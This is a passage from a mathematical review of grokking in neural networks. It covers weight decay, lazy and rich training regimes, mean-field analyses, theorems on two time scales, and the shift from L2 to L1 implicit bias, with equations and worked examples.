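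At these settings, the fast and slow stages overlap more than the derivation assumes. The smallest eigenvalue of $B$ is again about 0.0026, so the slowest noise weight takes about 380 time units to settle, not much less than $\ell$. The formula still works well. In runs with 400 samples, 360 noise features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, Gning and Dohmatob found that the time to the target grew linearly with $\ln(1/\theta_0)$, as predicted. Each tenfold reduction in $\theta_0$ adds about 1,150 time units.

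### Why weight decay of 0.001 prevents success

Since $\theta$ levels off at $1-\beta$, the student can reach the target only if $1-\beta$ exceeds 0.83, so $\beta$ must be below 0.17. In the worked case this means a weight decay below 0.00017. At $\lambda = 0.0001$ the student still succeeds, but the delay grows from 3,100 to about 3,900. At $\lambda = 0.001$,

$$\beta = \frac{0.001}{0.01\times 0.1} = 1,$$

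and the logistic equation becomes $d\theta/dt = -\theta^2/500$. Weight decay now cancels the whole push from the data, $\theta$ shrinks from its starting value towards zero, and test accuracy never leaves chance. With a signal ten times as strong, the same weight decay gives $\beta = 0.1$, and the student reaches 95%.

Weight decay hurts here because a weak feature needs large weights. The ideal solution has $u = v = 10$, so its squared weights sum to 200. After the fast stage, when the student relies on noise, the sum is about 11. The weight norm therefore rises while the student generalizes, and the penalty favours memorization. In the ridge regression of Xu and colleagues, by contrast, late improvement comes only from shrinking weights.

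The product also makes weight decay act as an L1 penalty on the informative feature, because the smallest value of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(u^2+v^2)$ for a given $\theta$ is $\lambda|\theta|/\varepsilon$. L1 penalties helped in the models of Žunkovič and Ilievski because they removed weights that should be zero, but here the penalty removes the informative feature's weight, which is the only one that matters.

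### How close to the threshold?

A small $\varepsilon$ produces a slow stage at any $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, far from the critical ratio, the student in the worked case still takes about 510 time units to reach 95% test accuracy. But noise then explains only half the labels' variance, and training accuracy stops at 85% after the fast stage. Fitting 95% of the training data early requires a $\gamma$ of at least about 0.73. In this model, early memorization requires a shortage of data, which also multiplies the delay caused by the weak signal.

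The delay is less sensitive to the amount of data than in the transformer experiments. At $\gamma = 0.9$, removing 1% of the samples lengthens it by 11%, about a quarter of the effect that Power and colleagues measured. A smaller $1-\gamma$ would raise this figure but would also require a smaller $\varepsilon$, because the derivation assumes that $\varepsilon$ is well below $1-\gamma$. The student also receives a feature that already determines the label. Gning and Dohmatob motivate their set-up with sparse parity, a task in which the label is the product of a few unknown inputs, but they leave out the search for those inputs. A network that learns arithmetic from bare symbols has to do a similar search before it has any informative feature to amplify.

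## The transition from fixed features to learned features

According to Kumar and colleagues, the network first fits the training data with the features it has at initialization, and the slow part of grokking is the search for useful features. Gning and Dohmatob leave out this search.

### A network with a quadratic target

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer network whose inputs $x$ have $D$ Gaussian entries of variance $1/D$. The network has $N$ hidden neurons with weight vectors $w_i$, and the target depends on a single direction $\beta$:

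$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\left(w_i\cdot x + \frac{\epsilon}{2}(w_i\cdot x)^2\right), \qquad y(x) = \tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2.$$

The output scale $\alpha$ multiplies the whole output, and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of each neuron's quadratic part. Training updates only the hidden weights, although the delay also appears when the output weights are updated too. It uses plain gradient descent on the squared error, without weight decay.

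The output depends on the hidden weights only through their mean and their second moment:

$$\bar w = \frac1N\sum_i w_i, \qquad M = \frac1N\sum_i w_iw_i^\top, \qquad f(x) = \alpha\,\bar w\cdot x + \frac{\alpha\epsilon}{2}\,x^\top M x.$$

In a wide network with random starting weights, $\bar w$ is close to zero and $M$ is close to the identity matrix. The initial NTK is then proportional to $x\cdot x' + \epsilon^2(x\cdot x')^2$. Its eigenvalue is $1/D$ for linear functions of the input and $2\epsilon^2/D^2$ for nearly all quadratic ones. (The paper's main text has $2\epsilon/D^2$, but the derivation in the appendix gives $2\epsilon^2/D^2$.) For $D = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, a network that kept this kernel would learn linear functions 20,000 times as fast as quadratic ones. The initial features therefore suit the target badly, because it is purely quadratic.

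Fitting the data with the initial NTK (kernel regression) would also need a lot of data, because it has to estimate all 5,150 coefficients of the linear and quadratic functions of 100 inputs. A network that finds the direction $\beta$ needs a number of samples proportional to $D$ instead of $D^2$. Between these two amounts of data, only a network that learns features can generalize.

### Output scale and laziness

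The gradient of the output is proportional to $\alpha$, so Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by $\alpha^2$. Each step then moves the weights by an amount proportional to $1/\alpha$ and the output by an amount that does not depend on $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is ten times larger, the network fits the data as fast as before, but its features change ten times more slowly. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the features stop changing and training becomes kernel regression.

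Larger starting weights have a similar effect. Kumar and colleagues find that when the starting weights of a two-layer network are multiplied by a factor $\sigma$, the product $\alpha\sigma^2$ controls both the relative change in the weights and the final test loss. They conclude that large initial weights caused grokking in earlier experiments by making the network lazy. Nam and colleagues add that enlarging the targets or shrinking the inputs also takes a network out of the lazy regime, and describe grokking as the result of a poor initialization.

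### Three sources of test error

Suppose $|\beta|^2 = D$, so that $\beta\cdot x$ has variance 1. The test loss is then

$$L_{\text{test}} = \frac14\left(1 - \frac{\alpha\epsilon}{D}\operatorname{Tr}M\right)^2 + \frac{1}{2D^2}\left|\alpha\epsilon M - \beta\beta^\top\right|^2 + \frac{\alpha^2}{D}|\bar w|^2.$$

The first term is the error in the overall size of the quadratic output, and the second measures how poorly the weights align with $\beta$. The third penalizes any linear output, which the target does not contain.

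All three terms vanish only if $\bar w = 0$ and $M = \beta\beta^\top/(\alpha\epsilon)$. The trace of $M$ is the average squared length of the weight vectors. It starts at $D$ and has to reach $D/(\alpha\epsilon)$, which is 40 times larger when $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$. The weight norm therefore rises as the network generalizes. Kumar and colleagues observed this rise in their runs and cite it as evidence against theories in which generalizing solutions have smaller weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalization as unclear.

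### The training curve, step by step

At first the output is close to zero and both losses are about 0.75, the mean square of the target. The network then learns a linear function, which is what its initial kernel learns fastest. Since the target has no linear part, this function can only fit accidental correlations in the training set, as the noise features do in Gning and Dohmatob's classifier.

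With $P$ training samples and $\gamma = D/P$ below 1, a complete linear fit would lower the training loss to $0.75(1-\gamma)$ and raise the test loss to $0.75/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the training loss would halve and the test loss would double. The quadratic part of the initial kernel can lower the training loss further, but it does so more slowly and doesn't recover $\beta$ unless there are thousands of samples.

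Meanwhile the weights slowly turn towards $\beta$. Kumar and colleagues split the test loss from one run into the three terms and found that the linear term caused the initial peak. The alignment began to improve after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, the linear term shrank, and the test loss fell late.

The same calculation suggests why grokking needs an intermediate amount of data. At $\gamma = 0.1$, where data is plentiful, the linear fit would change either loss by only about a tenth, so the two curves would stay close together. With very few samples, the network can fit everything with its initial features and has too little information to find $\beta$. Kumar and colleagues found that the network failed to generalize with 50 samples, generalized late with 120, and generalized without a delay with 500.

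Without weight decay, only the remaining training error can drive feature learning, which limits how fast the features can change. Under gradient flow, the weights move at speed $|\nabla L|$ and the training loss $L$ falls at rate $|\nabla L|^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights can move a distance of at most $\sqrt{TL}$ in a time $T$ after the loss has reached $L$. If the weights must move a distance of 10 to reach useful features and the training loss is 0.01, learning those features takes at least 10,000 time units. A good early fit therefore causes a long delay, and under squared error a perfect fit would stop training before the network had learned any features.

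### Testing output scale and alignment

On the quadratic target, raising $\alpha$ steadily lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay. In the limit of large $\alpha$, the network generalized poorly no matter how long it trained. Kumar and colleagues also found the delay with cubic and quartic targets, for which they used more data.

Lowering $\epsilon$ also lengthened the delay, and it reduced the final test loss because a network with worse initial features had to learn better ones. This is weaker evidence about alignment than it seems, because the pull that turns the weights towards $\beta$ is proportional to $\epsilon$. A small $\epsilon$ therefore slows feature learning as well as making the initial kernel less suitable.

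A cleaner experiment leaves the network alone and changes the labels. Kumar and colleagues measure alignment by

$$\frac{y^\top K_0\,y}{\|K_0\|\,|y|^2},$$

where $y$ is the vector of labels, $K_0$ is the matrix of initial NTK values and $\|K_0\|$ is the root of the sum of its squared entries. If $y$ is an eigenvector of $K_0$, this is its eigenvalue divided by $\|K_0\|$, so alignment is highest for the first eigenvector and falls from there. With the first eigenvector as labels, the training and test losses fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalized. More data let the network generalize on harder labels. In a further test, adding a small part of the final solution to the starting weights removed the initial rise in test loss.

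Kumar and colleagues define grokking more loosely than Power and colleagues' curves would suggest. They require only that the training loss falls at first while the test loss does not, and that the test loss falls later, even if the network does not fit the training data well in between. On a modular arithmetic task with no weight decay, one of their two-layer networks reached perfect training accuracy after about 2,000 steps and generalized after 3,000 to 4,000, at most twice as many. In Power and colleagues' division run, generalizing took about a thousand times as many steps as fitting the training data.

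### MNIST, transformers and student-teacher networks

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had produced grokking on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, by enlarging the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues kept the large weights and reduced $\alpha$. The delay shrank continuously and disappeared at $\alpha = 0.0001$. This is good evidence that large weights alone do not cause the delay.

They also trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with AdamW, a version of Adam with decoupled weight decay. The delay vanished at $\alpha = 0.15$. Weight decay and output scale had opposite effects:

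| Output scale $\alpha$ | Weight decay $\lambda$ | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | long |
| 0.5 | 5 | none |
| 1.4 | 5 | long |

Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay keeps changing the NTK and so forces the network out of the lazy regime, at a rate proportional to the weight decay coefficient $\lambda$. This would explain grokking delays inversely proportional to $\lambda$, but fixed-feature models such as ridge regression predict the same relation.

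The account does not fully explain the transformer's delayed generalization. The transformer's training loss soon departed from that of its linearized version, the model with the NTK held fixed, so it left the lazy regime well before it generalized, yet it still grokked. Kumar and colleagues accept that the lazy-to-rich transition is a sufficient but not a necessary mechanism for delayed generalization. *Why Do You Grok?*, which analyses the growth of the NTK in modular addition, calls output scaling only a rough proxy for the rate of feature learning.

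The student-teacher experiment adds little evidence. A tanh network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons learned from a teacher network with the same architecture, and changing $\alpha$ lengthened or removed the delay in accuracy. But an output counted as accurate if its error was below 0.001, and Kumar and colleagues show in their appendix that the delay in the original version of this task depends on that threshold. The training and test losses fell together throughout.

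### Dynamical mean-field theory

Kumar and colleagues derive the test loss from $\bar w$ and $M$ but do not predict how these evolve on a finite training set. *Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model* (Bordelon, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) predicts how they evolve using dynamical mean-field theory, a method physicists developed for disordered magnets.

In a large training problem, thousands of examples pull on each weight, and no single one matters much. Their combined pull acts like random noise plus a memory term, through which the weight's past affects it. The strength of the noise and the memory depends on how typical weights and errors behave, which in turn depends on the noise and the memory. The method solves for both together, replacing millions of coupled equations with equations for a few average quantities. The result is exact when $D$ and $P$ go to infinity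 with a fixed ratio. In that limit $P$ is far below $D^2$, so the initial kernel alone can never learn the quadratic target.

Bordelon and colleagues obtain the following gap between test and training loss, here with $\gamma = D/P$ (they write $\gamma$ for the inverse):

$$L_{\text{test}}(t) - L_{\text{train}}(t) \approx \frac{2\alpha\gamma}{N}\sum_{i,j}\int_0^t R_{ij}(t,s)\,C_{ij}(t,s)\,ds.$$

The response $R_{ij}(t,s)$ measures how far a small push on neuron $j$ at time $s$ still displaces neuron $i$ at time $t$. The correlation $C_{ij}(t,s)$ compares a training example's pull on neuron $i$ at time $t$ with its pull on neuron $j$ at time $s$, averaged over the training set. The gap therefore adds up what each example's earlier pulls still contribute to the fit of that example.

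A test example gets no such contribution because the network never trains on it. If the network saw each training example only once, those examples would get none either, since the network would compute the error on each before learning from it. The training and test losses would then coincide. This is why Bordelon and colleagues call grokking in their model a "uniquely offline property", one that appears only with repeated training on the same data.

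A simple case shows how accurate the formula is. Let a linear model with one output start at zero and train on pure label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For small $\gamma$, the correlation stays at $\sigma^2$ and the response is $e^{-(t-s)}$, so the gap grows to $2\gamma\sigma^2$. The exact final gap is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\gamma} - (1-\gamma)\sigma^2.$$

At $\gamma = 0.1$ the formula gives $0.20\sigma^2$ and the exact value is $0.21\sigma^2$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the formula gives $1.8\sigma^2$, but the exact value is $9.9\sigma^2$. The formula is least accurate when data are scarce and overfitting is severe.

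Bordelon and colleagues compared numerical solutions of the full equations with networks of two hidden neurons and 3,500 inputs. They used 15 to 30 samples per input, or $\gamma$ between 0.03 and 0.07, and averaged over ten datasets. The predicted curves matched well, though less closely with less data and with larger $\alpha$.

The formula is not fully closed, since $R$ and $C$ are computed numerically. It also gives the size of the gap but not when it closes. The early growth of the alignment with $\beta$ is more informative about the timing. For small $\alpha$ and plenty of data, Bordelon and colleagues find that this alignment grows as $e^{3\epsilon t/2}$, in units where the speed of the weights does not depend on $\alpha$. In the units of Kumar and colleagues, the growth rate becomes proportional to $\epsilon/\alpha$, while the speed of the initial linear fit depends on neither $\epsilon$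 nor $\alpha$. The delay should therefore be roughly proportional to $\alpha/\epsilon$, which agrees with the direction of both effects in the experiments.

### Networks that generalize first and overfit later

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, use the same method and find the opposite order of events. Their network also averages over its $m$ hidden neurons, but they train its output weights as well. The target again depends on one direction, but it now has a linear part, and the labels are noisy. They use no weight decay. The number of samples grows in proportion to the number of weights, and most of their examples have 0.3 samples per first-layer weight, so the network can fit the noise completely.

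Whether the network starts lazy depends on the initial size of the output weights, which plays the role of $\alpha$. When the output weights are of order 1 (the mean-field scaling), the hidden weights must move a lot to change the output, so the network learns features immediately. Small movements are enough when the output weights are of order $\sqrt m$, so the network starts lazy.

| Time | Output weights start at order 1 | Output weights start at order $\sqrt m$ |
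|---|---|---|
| About $1/m$ | Little change | The network learns the linear part of the target; training and test error fall together |
| About 1 | The network learns the target direction; training and test error fall together | Hidden weights move, but not towards the target direction; only the training error falls |
| About $m$ or later | Training error goes to zero, test error rises | Training error goes to zero if it has not already; test error rises |

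The mean-field network overfits late because fitting noise requires large output weights. A classical bound on network complexity implies that their average size must reach order $\sqrt m$, or roughly a hundred times the starting size in a network of 10,000 neurons. The output weights grow slowly, so larger networks start to overfit later. As the output weights grow, the hidden weights lose their alignment with the target direction, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. The final test error is close to that of a method with fixed features.

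Neither column shows grokking. The lazy network memorizes and stays at a high test error, much like Kumar and colleagues' network at very large $\alpha$, while the mean-field network resembles theirs at small $\alpha$. Their model generalizes late at intermediate $\alpha$, where the network is lazy enough to fit the data first but still adapts its features. Label noise also matters, because fitting noisy labels perfectly requires memorizing the noise, and long training pulls the network away from the target. Kumar and colleagues' labels are noise-free, so a network that has found $\beta$ can fit the training data perfectly.

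Montanari and Urbani's time scales rest on an approximation that treats the network's errors as Gaussian, though the predictions match training runs on two-layer networks with 200 inputs. They prove a weaker result, that under mean-field scaling the gap between test and training error stays small for times well below $m^{1/4}$, where $m$ is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, $m^{1/4}$ is 10, whereas the approximate theory predicts overfitting at a time of order 10,000.

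Networks can lose features even without overfitting. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, find the same loss of alignment in very wide networks that see each example only once. Whether this loss happens depends on the strength of the target's main nonlinear term and on the initial size of the output weights. Overfitting can also follow grokking. Prakash and Martin, in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, call this phase "anti-grokking".

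### A lazy-to-rich transition at a predictable time

In a simpler network, the time of the transition follows from a short calculation. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, study a linear model in which each weight is a difference of two squares, $w = \frac12(u^2 - v^2)$. Both $u$ and $v$ start at $\alpha$, which here stands for the size of the initial weights. Gradient flow with weight decay changes $u$ and $v$ in opposite proportions in response to the data, so the data have no effect on their product. Only weight decay does, and $uv = \alpha^2e^{-\lambda t}$. With unlimited data and a teacher weight $w^*$, this gives

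$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\sqrt{w^2 + \alpha^4e^{-2\lambda t}}\,(w - w^*) - \lambda w.$$

The square root is the learning speed of the weight. While the second term under it dominates, every weight learns at the same speed, about $\alpha^2$ at first. The model behaves like ordinary linear regression and fits the data in a time of order $1/\alpha^2$. Once $\alpha^2e^{-\lambda t}$ has fallen to about 1, at

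$$t \approx \frac{2\ln\alpha}{\lambda},$$

the speed of each weight depends on its own size, so large weights adapt quickly and small ones hardly grow. For $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the initial fit takes a few hundredths of a time unit and the transition comes at $t \approx 460$.

This produces grokking when there are fewer samples than inputs and the teacher uses only a few of the inputs. The lazy phase fits the training data with many small weights and generalizes poorly. In the rich phase, weight decay on $u$ and $v$ acts as an L1 penalty on $w$, as it did on the product of weights in Gning and Dohmatob's model. This penalty removes most of the unnecessary weights. When Nishiyama and Imaizumi divided time by $\ln\alpha$ in simulations with 200 inputs, the transition times for different large values of $\alpha$ coincided.

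They describe the transition as sharp because its duration does not grow with $\alpha$. But the common learning speed takes a time of $1/\lambda$ to fall by a factor of $e$, so the delay is only about $2\ln\alpha$ times as long as the transition, or 4.6 times for $\alpha = 10$. The derivation of the time scales is also heuristic. Nishiyama and Imaizumi prove that the mean-field equations hold for a slightly modified network over any fixed time span, but they do not prove the separation into two phases.

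Without weight decay, the model never makes the transition. With large $\alpha$ and too few samples, it stays close to the poor solution it found in the lazy phase. The learning speed of each weight equals $\frac12(u^2+v^2)$, half the squared norm of the two parameters that determine it, so this model can become rich only as its weight norm falls. In Kumar and colleagues' network, by contrast, the norm rises while the features improve.

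## Slow norm reduction after the training data are fitted

The network of Nishiyama and Imaizumi leaves the lazy regime only if weight decay shrinks its weights. A more general account attributes grokking to the same slow shrinkage. When a model has more weights than the training data can determine, the weight vectors that fit the data perfectly form a continuous set. Training quickly reaches one point in this set, and weak weight decay then slowly moves the weights through the set towards a point of smaller norm. The model groks if it generalizes badly at the first point and well at the last. Theorems describe this movement for a wide range of models, but they prove that generalization is bad at the first point and good at the last for only a few.

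### A curve of perfect fits

Let a model compute $f(x) = u^2x_1 + v^2x_2$, and train it on a single example, $x = (1,2)$ with label 2. The training loss is zero wherever $u^2 + 2v^2 = 2$, which is an ellipse. Write $r = u^2 + 2v^2 - 2$ for the training error. Gradient flow on $\frac12 r^2$ with weight decay gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -2ru - \lambda u, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -4rv - \lambda v.$$

Without weight decay, $r$ would shrink at the rate $4u^2 + 16v^2$, which is never below 8 on the ellipse, so the model fits its example within about one time unit. After that, an error of order $\lambda$ remains, which is just enough to stop weight decay from pulling the weights off the ellipse. Weight decay still moves them along the ellipse at a speed proportional to $\lambda$, so any sizeable change takes a time of order $1/\lambda$.

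The slow path follows from one more equation. The training error cancels out of the ratio $v/u^2$, which leaves

$$\frac{v}{u^2} = \frac{v_0}{u_0^2}\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

Suppose the teacher is $y = x_2$, both weights start at 10, and $\lambda = 0.001$. The model fits its example before $t = 0.5$ and then moves as follows:

| Time | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Squared norm | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
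| 1 | 1.93 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.61 | 0.19 | 1.81 | 3.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 1.2 |
| 3,000 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.24 |
| 4,700 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The same training example also fits the teacher $y = 2x_1$. The equations for $u$ and $v$ are the same for both teachers, so every step of training would be identical. With this teacher, however, the test loss would be 0.007 after the fast stage and would then rise towards 5.

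The example also shows that the norms of the early and late solutions do not determine the delay. If both weights start at 100 instead of 10, the squared norm after the fast stage is 2.00 instead of 1.96, but the test loss does not reach 0.01 until $t \approx 7{,}000$. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* computes the delay from the ratio of these norms, so it would predict almost no change in the delay.

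### The theorem on two time scales

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that this picture holds for a general training loss $F$. They study the flow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla F(w) - \lambda w$$

from a fixed starting point as $\lambda$ goes to zero, under two assumptions. The first is that $F$ is smooth and well behaved (polynomials, exponentials and logarithms all qualify) and that training without weight decay keeps the weights bounded, in which case they converge to some point. The second concerns the connected set of stationary points around that limit. It must be a smooth curve or surface, and $F$ must rise away from it with a curvature that stays above some positive constant. The ellipse meets both conditions, with a curvature of at least 8.

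The theorem then describes each stage. Over any fixed length of time, the weights follow the path that they would take without weight decay, ever more closely as $\lambda$ shrinks. To describe the slow stage, Boursier and colleagues measure time as $s = \lambda t$. In this time, the weights approach the solution of

$$\frac{dw}{ds} = -P(w)\,w,$$

which starts where the fast stage ends. The matrix $P(w)$ projects onto the directions in which the set of stationary points extends. The vector $-w$ points straight to the origin, so this flow reduces the norm as steeply as it can without leaving the set.

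The proof also shows when the fast stage gives way to the slow one. At time $t$, weight decay has displaced the weights by at most a constant times $\lambda t e^{ct}$, where $c$ bounds how fast the gradient of $F$ can change. At $t = \ln(1/\lambda)/(2c)$ this bound is still of order $\sqrt\lambda\,\ln(1/\lambda)$, so the fast stage has had time to converge and the slow one has hardly begun.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives a similar result for squared loss, with a short argument for why the weights stay near the perfect fits. Gradient flow never increases the sum of the training loss and the penalty, so once training has reached a perfect fit with weights $w_0$, the training loss can never again exceed $\lambda|w_0|^2$ (Musat's penalty has no factor of one half).

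The end of the slow stage is less certain. Boursier and colleagues prove that, for small $\lambda$, training ends near a KKT point, where no small move along the set lowers the norm to first order. Such a point need not have the smallest norm. On the ellipse, the KKT point $(\sqrt2, 0)$ has the largest norm. But if the slow flow converges to a strict local minimum of the norm, training ends there too.

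They call their theorem a purely optimization-based result. It does not assume that the fast stage fits the training data, since the set may consist of local minima with a positive loss. The theorem excludes networks with ReLU activations, which are not smooth, and classifiers that can separate their training data, because their weights would grow forever without weight decay. It also does not prove how well either solution generalizes. The early solution has been observed to generalize badly when the starting weights are large, and the late one is expected to generalize well because its norm is smaller. For ridge regression, Xu and colleagues proved all three facts of grokking.

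### The missing endpoints

In one experiment, Boursier and colleagues trained a model of the form $UV^\top$, a product of two factors, to complete a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half of its entries, with $\lambda = 0.001$. The training loss was close to zero by $t \approx 1$, when the singular values of $UV^\top$ were still large. From $t \approx 100$, all but three of them decayed, and by $t \approx 10^4$ the model had recovered the true matrix.

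Weight decay favours low rank here because the smallest value of $\frac12(|U|^2 + |V|^2)$ for a given product is the product's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. A penalty on this sum removes small singular values, just as an L1 penalty removes small weights.

But the theorem does not cover convergence to such a solution. When the factors can represent a matrix of any rank, the set of stationary points is not smooth at rank-deficient matrices. The same problem occurs at sparse solutions of diagonal linear networks, in which each input has a weight of the form $u^2 - v^2$. Convergence to these low-rank or sparse solutions would explain late generalization. Boursier and colleagues can describe the path only while it stays away from them, and leave convergence to them as an open problem.

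Musat argues that such singular points should rarely matter, because for almost every choice of training labels the set of perfect fits contains none. The exceptions include labels from a sparse teacher, which are the ones that make sparsity useful. Near a solution with $k$ non-zero weights, a diagonal network can change its training outputs in only $k$ independent directions, so the solution is singular whenever there are more than $k$ examples. Identifying the teacher normally takes more than $k$ examples.

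Boursier and colleagues also write that, to their knowledge, regression cannot grok without weight decay. The regression models of Levi and colleagues and of Kumar and colleagues generalize late without it, but this counts as grokking only if the definition does not require a perfect fit to the training data during the delay. Gning and Dohmatob contrast their classifier with Boursier and colleagues' theorem because the classifier's slow stage comes from a weak signal and requires no weight decay.

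### Large starting weights and the switching time

The theorem on two time scales gives little detail about the early solution. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) identify this solution for networks with large starting weights. Their networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^h$ for some fixed $h$. The weights start at $\alpha\bar\theta$, where $\bar\theta$ is a fixed vector for which the output is zero and $\alpha$ is large. Weight decay is small, proportional to a negative power of $\alpha$.

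At first, weight decay shortens the weight vector to about $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\bar\theta$ and hardly turns it. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in direction, measured after rescaling the weights back to the size of $\bar\theta$. The output is then approximately

$$f(x) \approx \left(\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\right)^h\, \nabla f(\bar\theta; x)\cdot\Delta.$$

While the first factor is large, a tiny $\Delta$ is enough to fit the data, so the network behaves like a linear model on its initial NTK features. Ordinary lazy training keeps the whole weight vector nearly fixed, whereas here its length may shrink many times over. The factor falls to about 1 at

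$$t \approx \frac{\ln\alpha}{\lambda},$$

and from then on the network can keep its fit only by changing direction substantially. This is the same switch that Nishiyama and Imaizumi place at $2\ln\alpha/\lambda$, because their $\lambda$ shrinks each underlying weight at the rate $\lambda/2$. On the ellipse, too, $v/u^2$ passes 1 at $\ln\alpha/\lambda$.

Lyu and colleagues prove results for times just before and after $\ln\alpha/\lambda$, in the limit as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. For any small $c$, the network at time $(1-c)\ln\alpha/\lambda$ computes the linear fit on its NTK features that has the largest margin in classification or the smallest norm in regression. Its weights are close to a KKT point of the corresponding problem for the full network at some time between $\ln\alpha/\lambda$ and $(1+c)\ln\alpha/\lambda$. The transition is therefore sharp relative to the time already elapsed,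 although it may still last for a time of order $1/\lambda$.

Experiments on modular addition support this time scale. With $\eta = 0.002$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, a two-layer ReLU network reached 100% training accuracy within a million steps, and its test accuracy jumped about ten million steps into training, compared with a $1/(\eta\lambda)$ of five million steps. The jump came later with larger starting weights and earlier with stronger weight decay, until the weight decay was strong enough to prevent a good fit to the training data. Without weight decay, the network still eventually generalized perfectly, but the improvement was gradual. After correcting for momentum, Kim also found that the delay in modular addition grew almost exactly in proportion to $1/(\eta\lambda)$.

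### From an L2 bias to an L1 bias

In the diagonal linear network, the switch can change which solution the network approaches. When all its weights start at $\alpha$, its initial NTK is that of an ordinary linear model. The early solution is therefore the L2 solution, the linear classifier with the largest margin for a given sum of squared weights. Late in training, weight decay on $u$ and $v$ acts as an L1 penalty on $u^2 - v^2$, as in the model of Nishiyama and Imaizumi, and the network moves towards the L1 solution.

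Lyu and colleagues test this on inputs with $d$ entries of $\pm1$, of which only $k$ affect the label. They show that on the order of $kd$ samples are enough for the L2 solution to generalize, while on the order of $k^2\ln d$ are enough for the L1 solution. With $d = 100{,}000$ and $k = 3$, these are 300,000 and about 100, ignoring constants. They trained their network on 256 samples. It fitted them quickly, performed badly on test data for a long time, and then reached 100% test accuracy.

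In this example, the L2 solution fails with 256 samples. It is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and a weighted sum of 256 random vectors in 100,000 dimensions has a correlation of at most about $\sqrt{256/100{,}000} \approx 5\%$ with the teacher, which limits test accuracy to roughly 52%. The first of the two sample counts does not prove this failure, because it is only a sufficient number of samples.

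The part of the argument about late training is weaker. Lyu and colleagues prove convergence to the direction of a KKT point but not that this point is the L1 solution, although they expect that existing methods could show it. Their formula also gives no meaningful switching time for their experiment, because the starting weights have a total norm of 128, or only about 0.29 for each of the 200,000 weights, which makes $\ln\alpha$ negative.

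Their second example comes closer to a complete proof of grokking. A model fills in the missing entries of a symmetric matrix, which it represents as $UU^\top - VV^\top$, with $U$ and $V$ starting as multiples of the identity matrix. Lyu and colleagues prove that the early solution fits every observed entry but fills every other entry with zero. They also prove that, for a low-rank matrix whose information is spread over many rows, training from slightly perturbed starting weights eventually recovers the whole matrix with a small error. This takes on the order of $d\ln^2d$ observed entries for a $d \times d$ matrix. They don't establish when this recovery occurs, because the proof applies only to the limit of infinitely long training.

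They illustrate the result with a 97 × 97 multiplication table whose values are scaled below 1. The model is trained on 5% of the entries, fits them in about ten steps, and recovers the rest after about a million. With $\alpha = 10$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the formula for the switching time gives 230,000 steps, which is too early by a factor of about four.

### Losing generalization late

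The switch from L2 to L1 helps only if the teacher is sparse. Lyu and colleagues reverse the outcome by drawing a random teacher that depends on all the inputs and pushing the two classes far apart along the teacher's direction. With only 32 training examples, the L2 solution is close enough to this direction to classify all test data correctly. The L1 solution relies on few inputs, so it misses most of those the teacher depends on.

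The diagonal network again fits the training data first, this time with 100% test accuracy. Much later, its test accuracy suddenly drops to nearly 50%. Lyu and colleagues call this "misgrokking". The theorem applies to both grokking and misgrokking, and the weight norm falls in both.

### Penalties on sparsity and rank

If grokking depends on a match between the penalty and the target, penalties other than weight decay should also produce it, as Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) claim in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*. In one experiment, they trained an ordinary linear model to recover a teacher with 5 non-zero weights out of 100 from 30 samples. With an L1 penalty of strength 0.00001 and a learning rate of 0.1, the model fitted the samples first and recovered the teacher much later. A nuclear-norm penalty had the same effect when the task was to recover a 10 ×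 10 matrix of rank 2 from 70 observed entries.

Weight decay fails on the first task. As in the default experiment of Xu and colleagues, it removes large starting weights and so makes the test error drop abruptly, but it doesn't recover any of the teacher outside the span of the training inputs. With 30 random samples and 100 features, about 70% of the teacher's squared length lies outside that span. Notsawo and colleagues call this late drop in test error "grokking without understanding".

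If depth is added by making each weight $w$ a product of $m$ trainable factors, weight decay on the factors penalizes $w$ in proportion to $|w|^{2/m}$. This penalty favours sparsity when $m \ge 2$, and Notsawo and colleagues observed grokking in deeper versions of the model with large starting weights and no L1 penalty.

Their general theorem says that a penalty of strength $\lambda$ needs about

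$$\frac{D^2}{\eta\lambda\delta}$$

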